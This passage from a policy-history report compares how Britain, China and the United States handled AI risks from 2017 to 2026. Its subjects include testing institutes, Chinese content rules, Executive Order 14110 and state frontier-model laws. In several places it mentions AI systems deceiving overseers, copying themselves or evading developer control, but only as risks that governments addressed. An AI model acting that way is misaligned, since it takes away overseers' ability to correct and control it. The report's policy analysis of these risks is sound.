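The notes also point to an administrative reason for omission, unrelated to balancing innovation against rights. Britain's public register of civil emergencies covered events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. An official in 2019 who believed that AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but only after 2030, would have had to leave it off the register, although that probability was 2,000 times the minimum.

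### Ten months later

The first progress report, published in July 2022 as the action plan for the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), contained nothing on AGI, long-term AI safety or catastrophic risk. It also did not mention the horizon scanning, which should have started by March. It did cover much smaller matters, such as the Rural Payments Agency's work on updating a map of England's crops and the tax authority's early work on its own AI strategy.

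Silence is weak evidence that nobody did the work, especially if it involved the security services. But secrecy can't fully explain the silence, because the same report described an internal ethics policy at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Most likely, the two actions had no budget and no minister who wanted to show results.

The strategy had also promised a White Paper on regulation in early 2022. The progress report moved it to the end of the year, and the White Paper appeared in March 2023.

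### The White Paper's five principles

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles using the powers they already had, rather than creating an AI regulator or putting the principles into law. Ministers expected to add a legal duty later, but it would have applied to the regulators, requiring them to take the principles into account.

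The method works when a use of AI clearly falls under an existing regulator. If a company's software rejects disabled applicants, equality and data protection law apply, and the fairness principle helps regulators interpret them. But no regulator is obviously responsible for a general-purpose model that evades its developer's instructions before anyone has put it into a product. American officials left the same gap in 2020 when they told each agency to consider risks within its own authority.

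The White Paper briefly addressed catastrophic risk, describing existential risks from AGI and biological risks from AI as unlikely but very serious, and proposed that central government monitor them. British officials had acknowledged the risk in writing since 2021, though they had done little about it, so nobody had to revive a rejected idea, unlike in Washington in 2016.

### From White Paper to summit in seven months

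In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models with an initial £100 million. At first its purpose was both to help Britain build and adopt such models and to make them safe. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss safe development and "the right approach to governance", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to lead the taskforce, which was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

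On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or accidentally. They were particularly concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about controlling systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions. The Declaration also covered bias, privacy and fairness.

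Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the announcement short on detail. Governments also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the science of AI safety, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day, and Hogarth remained its chair. It had spent four months building a team that could evaluate the risks of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called this the first such team inside a G7 government. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023). The Office for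 AI had received a similar task in 2021, but the new institute had staff who could test models themselves.

### Why the government moved

New models, the obvious cause, only partly explain the timing. When the White Paper was published, ChatGPT had been out for four months and the stronger GPT-4 for two weeks. Officials may have been too far into drafting to start again. A White Paper has to pass through many departments, whereas a prime minister can set up a taskforce within weeks.

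In late March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the end of May, leading researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of the three companies that Sunak had met six days earlier signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The taskforce already existed by then, so the statement can't have caused its creation, but it may have helped turn a body with a partly industrial purpose into one that concentrated on testing.

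By 2023, people who had worried about these risks for years were also close to the government. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advised the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of them prioritise extreme risks. Christiano's research organisation was a technical partner for the summit. Reporters described a similar network of advisers in Washington.

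Such links are good evidence of access, but some of the money arrived too late to explain the change. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support* records a 2024 grant of £4 million to the think tank behind *Future Proof*. The grant came three years after the strategy, although the think tank had other funding earlier. The taskforce's advisory board also included Bengio and senior national security figures, so it is hard to separate the funded network's influence from that of scientists or security officials who reached the same view.

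Sunak's wish for international standing is better documented. He promoted the summit as a chance to start developing global safety standards, and the choice of Bletchley reflected his hope that Britain could again be at the centre of a world-leading project, as The San Juan Daily Star reported. The national strategy's goal had been to make Britain an AI superpower. Britain had fewer large AI companies than the United States, but it could still lead in testing their systems. In 2023, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* combined the two aims by proposing a national laboratory for safe AI and a model of regulation that would attract start-ups.

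These causes combined as John Kingdon described. ChatGPT made the problem visible, researchers had a proposal ready, and the prime minister had a political reason to act. The advisers' role explains the choice of a testing institute better than it explains the timing, since people with similar views had won only two unfunded actions in 2021.

The innovation side of the old framing also survived. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, both because it believed in encouraging innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The first reason is almost exactly the old framing, and it limited what the government did about the risk without keeping the risk off the agenda. The second is an argument about evidence, which a government with no interest in growth could also have made.

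### Critics of the summit

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter before the summit that called it a missed opportunity and complained that people already affected by AI, such as workers dismissed or monitored by software, had little part in it. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, repeated the charge that distant risks were drawing attention away from present harms and linked it to the organisers' business interests. The group pointed out that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in 2017 in Entrepreneur First, the company of Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative.

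Clifford answered the first complaint before a parliamentary committee. He said the agenda had included sessions on bias, discrimination, election interference and misinformation as well as misuse by bad actors, and that the organisers saw them all as "dimensions of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks, because 2024 was "not far away".

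His reply is fair about the agenda but answers the complaint about priorities less well, because the summit's lasting product was an institute for testing advanced models, and it produced no comparable body for harms at work. However, the workers the critics were concerned about already had some legal protection. An employee whom software treats unfairly because of her race can bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010, but nobody had an equivalent claim against a company for training a model it could not control.

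Suspicion about business interests grew when Clifford later joined Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* noted that the company already had Sunak. Clifford's later job does not show why he gave his earlier advice, and openDemocracy's main objection was to American dominance of British technology. But the 2023 arrangements suited the companies in one respect, because they gained regular contact with the government while their promises remained voluntary.

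The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit's results "relatively limited in focus" but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. The think tank also warned that Britain's influence might already have peaked, because other countries would host the next summits.

### From safety to security

The institute's early plans covered both kinds of risk to some extent. It intended to test models for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and for their effects on society. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described its researchers as looking for "current and future dangers" without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

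In February 2025 the Labour government, elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and presented security as a foundation for economic growth. The press reported at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If so, this removed those subjects from one institute's priorities but did not change equality law or the regulators who enforce it.

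The institute still worked on loss of control after it was renamed, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. The change mainly affected harms to rights, which the institute, the best-known British body working on AI, no longer covered.

### What developers had to do

Britain gave the extreme risks a growing institution, but its main AI policy documents added no legal duties for developers:

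| Step | Attention to extreme risks | New legal duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy, 2021 | Named loss of control and gave officials two tasks | None |
| Progress report, 2022 | None | None |
| White Paper, 2023 | A few lines, with central monitoring | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Central subject | None |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Own staff and budget for testing | None; access depended on agreement |

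The legal powers in the last row matter most in a dispute. A developer might refuse to let the institute test a new model before release, even if the institute's staff suspect it can help someone build a biological weapon. The staff could publish their concern or ask ministers to apply pressure, but they could not order the company to cooperate. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information about such a model and fine its developer.

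Ministers did have one related binding power. The National Security and Investment Act, which the 2021 strategy listed among its tools against "potentially concerning actors", lets them intervene when somebody buys a sensitive company. They could therefore stop a hostile state from acquiring a British AI laboratory, but the Act would not let them require the laboratory to test its models.

Both main parties came to accept that voluntary promises might not be enough. In February 2024, Sunak's government said that binding requirements on developers of the most capable systems would eventually be necessary. Labour went further in July, when it used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, to say it intended to place requirements on those developers. By the end of 2025, the government had still not introduced a bill to do so. Readers who need the legal position in late 2026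 will need to check the statute book for a later Act, because the institute's existence and its access to models don't show whether developers have a legal duty to cooperate.

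## China, 2017–2026

The Chinese government weighed AI development mainly against state security and social stability. It also addressed privacy and discrimination, but gave priority to the Communist Party's control over information. China is therefore a useful test of the framing explanation. If Western policy neglected extreme risks because it focused on individual rights, China's security-focused officials should have been more likely to address them.

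### "Safe, reliable, and controllable"

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The council aimed for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). It also warned that AI could disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle international relations, and promised to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable".

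"Controllable" is broad enough to exclude both a robot that ignores its operator and, to a party official, a news app that promotes whatever its readers like. "Safe" is ambiguous too. Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan proposed studying "robot alienation" with other countries, which was the closest it came to addressing loss of control. It didn't define the phrase, which could mean robots turning against people or something milder. Its priorities for monitoring AI's risks were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan also called for an early warning system for AI security, but it gave these tasks to officials and placed no specific duties on developers.

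On 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). One principle encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, subjects that the EU's expert group had moved to a footnote the month before. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. Peking and Tsinghua universities, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the text, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Packt Hub reported that the science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the academy, so the principles had some official standing, though no legal force.

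Three weeks later, an expert committee connected to the science ministry published eight principles of its own. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee asked for controllable systems and for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", a phrase that could cover superintelligence without naming it.

The same committee went further in its Ethical Norms of September 2021, writing that people should have the right to terminate an AI system's operation at any time and that developers and users should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The OECD did not add a comparable clause until 2024. But the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or mention penalties for breaking them, according to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The committee also said it had fully considered public concerns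 about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, so rights harms were familiar in Chinese AI ethics too.

### Three binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led work on the first binding rules. Its central task has always been to control online content.

| | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | December 2021 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
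| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Main harm | Algorithms choose the news people see, outside the party's control | Deepfakes and false news | Chatbots and image generators produce banned, false or discriminatory content |
| Main duties | Promote approved content; let users switch recommendations off; protect workers whom algorithms schedule | Label synthetic content; review users' requests and the results | Use lawful training data; keep to content rules; work to improve accuracy and prevent discrimination |
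| Regulators | CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator | CAC and the industry and public security ministries | CAC and six other bodies |

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The regulators signed the rules on it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, then decided they needed another set. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that labels suited fake videos better than they suited chatbots, whose text raised different problems.

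The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would have required providers to ensure that both training data and answers were "true and accurate". No developer of language models could promise this, because the models sometimes produce false statements. Chinese scholars and companies debated how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry, and the final version was much less restrictive. It also exempted developers who didn't offer their models to the public in China.

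All three sets of rules use the algorithm registry, a government database. A provider submits information about how it trained an algorithm, including the sources of its data, and does its own security assessment. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app. The duty to register applies to algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is the danger regulators designed the registry to address. They could also have used it to ask whether a model might resist correction or help someone build a weapon.

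A company might, for instance, run a simple chatbot for ten million customers and keep a far more capable model in its laboratory. It would have to register the chatbot but not the laboratory model, even if that model could design a pathogen, because the laboratory model has no public audience to influence. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, does not depend on a model's audience.

### Who shaped the rules

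Sheehan traced the origins of the rules using state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. Much of the drafting was done in private, so his account is stronger on where ideas came from than on why officials accepted them. He found little sign that President Xi Jinping had directed the details. Xi set broad goals, and officials, scholars, journalists and companies worked out the specifics.

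The first rules grew out of a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and would not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that algorithms made such editors even more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the choice of a headline, and now that an algorithm made the choice, officials feared losing control of the news rather than of the technology itself.

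Public anger also led regulators to address how algorithms affected delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described food delivery riders who ran red lights because algorithms gave them too little time. The reporting drew on years of fieldwork by sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The article spread quickly, and the CAC's draft of August 2021 included protections for such workers. Advisers told Sheehan that the article prompted these protections. But police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, which suggests that officials cared at least as much about calming the public as about workers' rights.

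Companies influenced the rules too. In a May 2020 report, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large entertainment business, called "deepfake" an unscientific name for AI-generated media, proposed "deep synthesis" instead, and asked governments not to obstruct innovation. Regulators adopted both the term and the report's broad definition, which included AI-written text and image enhancement, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation.

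Other ministries had their own priorities. The final rules on recommendation algorithms contained a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which signed the rules, probably asked for the ban. The science ministry, whose expert committee had written about human control, signed neither of the first two sets of rules.

This division of work helps explain why the committee's concern did not become a legal duty. The CAC knew how to regulate content, and it was unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitored what people said online. Loss of control did not threaten its existing work as Toutiao did, and no scandal had made it urgent. General-purpose models had similarly fallen outside the separate responsibilities of American agencies. Chinese researchers had raised the risk of loss of control by 2019, but the public record does not show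 whether anyone raised it with the CAC's drafters.

### Extreme risks enter the guidance

The first specific warnings came in February 2024, when the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services. In a short general passage, the committee told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. The document's detailed list of 31 risks mostly covered political content, discrimination, business secrets and other people's rights. A provider could therefore complete the prescribed tests without checking whether its model copied itself.

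TC260 gave the extreme risks more space that September in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The committee revised the Framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a third version from 2026. The Framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

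China's views on AI safety changed after the release of ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit, where China had joined the declaration on catastrophic harm. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), Sheehan wrote that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Researchers also gained their own organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest called its creation a pivotal moment for governing the most advanced AI in China, but expected the association to face substantial difficulties at home.

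Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and committed the state to better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. This commitment gives officials a basis for later rules, but it doesn't require developers to test a model for loss of control or for help with weapons.

### Human control in the talks with Trump

In September 2026, Xi echoed the language of the Ethical Norms at a White House summit, calling for AI to be kept under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Talks earlier that year had ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). This time the two governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

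Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's position rather than a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions.

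The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government released a written agreement to that effect, and nine days after the meeting neither had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

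Bessent also described its scope in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that selects a single vehicle to attack would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. Even the broader version covers only part of the control problem, because an officer could approve every strike while relying on a system that has misled her about the target.

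Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi called for human control of AI, but his appeal put no new duty on Chinese developers, and China's rules still concentrate on chatbot output.

### How much rights can explain

China's first binding AI rules contained no specific duties on loss of control or weapons, although their drafters put the party's control of information ahead of individual rights. Because China omitted these risks without taking a rights-first approach, the rights side of the framing cannot be the whole reason early laws omitted them.

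The innovation side of the framing fits China better than the rights side. The State Council wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the CAC softened its generative AI rules while companies and scholars were warning about the cost to industry. But the government imposed heavy costs on companies when it saw a threat to the party's authority, as it did with ByteDance. A wish for growth does not explain why officials accepted such costs to control content but not to address extreme risks.

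China is also not a fully independent case. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act before it fell behind schedule. They may have absorbed foreign ideas about which risks mattered. Still, China did not simply copy a foreign list of risks, since few other governments would have started with recommendation algorithms. A defender of the framing explanation could also point to the rights in China's rules on those algorithms, such as a user's right to an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects her interests. China's example weakens the claim that rights language displaced the extreme risks, but a country whose rules contained no such rights would be a better test.

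Like the West's early laws, the Chinese rules also mostly covered products already in use and harms that an existing office could handle. The *Renwu* article described a rider who drove into a junction seconds before the light changed and died under a bus. Within a year, the CAC had put protections for such workers into a draft regulation. In 2021 no AI system had escaped human control, so journalists had no comparable case to report.

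## United States, 2023–2026

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered both biased hiring software and AI models that might deceive the people overseeing them. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but states copied part of it into their own laws. By late 2026, those state laws had fared better than the country's best-known law on algorithmic discrimination.

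### One order, two kinds of risk

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) created the category "dual-use foundation model" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples covered both catastrophic misuse and loss of control: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception".

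The Commerce Department had to make developers of such models report three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour

Until NIST, the government's standards agency, had written guidance on these tests, companies also had to report any testing of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, or replicate itself.

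Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the trigger was computation. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster and model thresholds are related:

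10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so the smallest reportable cluster would need roughly a month to train a reportable model.

The EU later set its threshold ten times lower. Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold but not the American one, and outside estimates put GPT-4 below Llama 3.1. The American reporting rule therefore targeted the next generation of models.

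Biden used the Defense Production Act to apply the order to companies as well as agencies. The 1950 law helps the government secure supplies for national defence and lets it collect information from industry. Opponents objected that Congress had not written the law to supervise software research. Relying on it also limited the order, which required companies to report test results but not to pass the tests. A developer could have reported that its model helped novices make a nerve agent, then released the model the next day without breaking the reporting rule.

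The civil rights section relied instead on existing discrimination laws and the agencies that enforced them, which had no equivalent for frontier models. The Attorney General had to coordinate enforcement against algorithmic discrimination and report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to publish guidance on tenant screening. The section did not require the makers of hiring tools to file new reports.

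The order also named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a step to build on. The administration had put rights first in 2022, and a year later it was evidently able to add loss of control without giving up its earlier concerns. This counts against the idea that attention to rights had left no room for other risks.

### Who shaped the order

Company executives had publicly asked for something similar. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license models above a certain level of capability and test whether they could copy themselves. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for regulating uses of AI instead of the technology itself. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the subcommittee that within two or three years, AI might greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack.

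Also in July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks, among others. The order's temporary list of tests covered the same three subjects, so it partly turned a promise to run tests into a duty to report them. The companies had already agreed to the tests, which probably made the duty easier to impose.

Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft the order's reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later supported the British think tank behind *Future Proof*. In October, Politico had reported that another Open Philanthropy grantee, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, paid for fellows to work on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The evidence of influence on the order is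 much stronger for RAND than for the fellows, because working in a senator's office doesn't involve drafting a president's order. However, RAND has advised the government on security since the 1940s, so officials may have consulted it because they already wanted such rules.

Civil rights groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, asked the White House that August to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies. The order did not make the Blueprint law, but it led to a March 2024 budget office memo requiring agencies to test and monitor AI systems that affected people's rights or safety.

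A president doesn't have to consult the public on an executive order, so there are no public comments to compare with the text. Agencies do collect comments on AI rules and policies, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 of them from 40 federal consultations. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did. Companies therefore do not seem to overwhelm officials with technical sources, at least in writing. But the study did not cover private contacts, such as those Politico described.

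### What outlasted the revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a US Code note reproduced by Counsel Stack. Within days he signed a replacement that directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

The compulsory reports ended. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule. The AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but continued to test models for security risks by agreement with their developers. The budget office replaced its memo in April 2025 but still required agencies to assess "high-impact" uses of AI.

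The most durable part of the order was its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California and New York both used that figure in their laws, and South Korea's science ministry proposed it too.

### Two meanings of bias

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems were free from "top-down ideological bias".

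The Blueprint used "bias" to mean unequal treatment of people, while the plan used it mainly to mean a chatbot's political slant. A hiring tool that selected women at 70 per cent of the rate for men would clearly be biased in the Blueprint's sense, but might not be in the plan's.

By contrast, much of the 2023 order's security work continued. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers, a measure Biden's order had also pursued. It also recommended research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, since even their developers can't fully explain their behaviour. The plan did not restore compulsory reporting.

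The administration, which wanted to remove obstacles to AI companies, therefore dropped most of the work on discrimination but kept most of the work on weapons. National security was a reason to act that neither innovation nor individual rights had provided. But testing still required the companies' agreement, as it did in Britain.

### Four state bills

Congress passed no general AI law in these years, so states wrote their own. Colorado's law resembled the European rules on high-risk uses, while California and New York regulated the developers of the most capable models.

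| | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that is a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Training that takes over 10²⁶ operations and costs over $100 million | Training over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million | After amendment, close to SB 53 |
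| Harm | Unlawful discrimination against protected groups | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks or a model's own actions | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | After amendment, close to SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, risk management, impact assessments, notice and appeal | Reasonable care, a safety plan, the means to shut a model down, outside audits | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
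| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supporters | Consumer and labour groups | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Anthropic, the youth group Encode | AI safety groups, including Encode |
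| Opponents | Business groups, later xAI and the Justice Department | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms | Chamber of Progress and other industry groups | Industry groups and a technology-funded political committee |
| Status in late 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 despite concerns about its effect on technology companies. It was to take effect in February 2026, but legislators who met in August 2025 to revise it could agree only to delay it until 30 June 2026. Polis then brought together industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

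On 9 April 2026, xAI challenged the Colorado AI Act in court, claiming that it compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and violated equal protection (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the state required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

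Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit probably hurried the legislators, but the governor's group had been negotiating since the previous year. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time.

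Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). If software helps a landlord turn down a rental applicant, the landlord must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the applicant can correct false personal data and ask a person to reconsider. These rights help an applicant whom the software confused with a bad debtor. They help less if the data is accurate but the software systematically scores Black applicants lower, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions. The old law would have required the companies to look for such patterns. Discrimination claims are now left to existing law, though the new law sets out how a court divides fault between the software's developer and its user.

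Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing them. In October 2026, business groups still wanted more time to comply and asked him to revisit his draft rules (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

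California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, so an American statute now attaches duties to loss of control, though those duties are mainly about disclosure. A large developer must publish its methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and follow them, but the state does not set a minimum level of safety. The fine for a violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full duties.

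In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that loosened the bill and brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026).

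### The innovation argument against both

Opponents made much the same case against Colorado's law and SB 1047. Polis worried that a complicated set of state rules would burden companies and discourage new ones from forming. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed. Critics also worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers, who can't control how others use a model after its release.

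In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom made the innovation argument and also objected to the bill's whole approach. He wrote that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These tests suit laws that regulate uses of AI, such as Colorado's, better than laws that regulate models. His stronger objection was that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. The 2023 order had accounted for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 1047 had no equivalent.

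Colorado and California ended up with similar compromises. SB 24-205 and SB 1047 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent a harm, whereas the laws that replaced them mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The innovation argument therefore weakened duties whether the harm was discrimination or catastrophe. It can help explain why American AI laws were mild, but not why the earlier ones addressed discrimination rather than loss of control.

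The frontier laws may have met less resistance in the end because they affected fewer companies. SB 53's strictest duties cover a handful of developers, most of which already published safety frameworks. Colorado's first law covered banks, hospitals, employers and many others that had never trained a model, so many more organisations had a reason to object.

### What 18 state committees discussed

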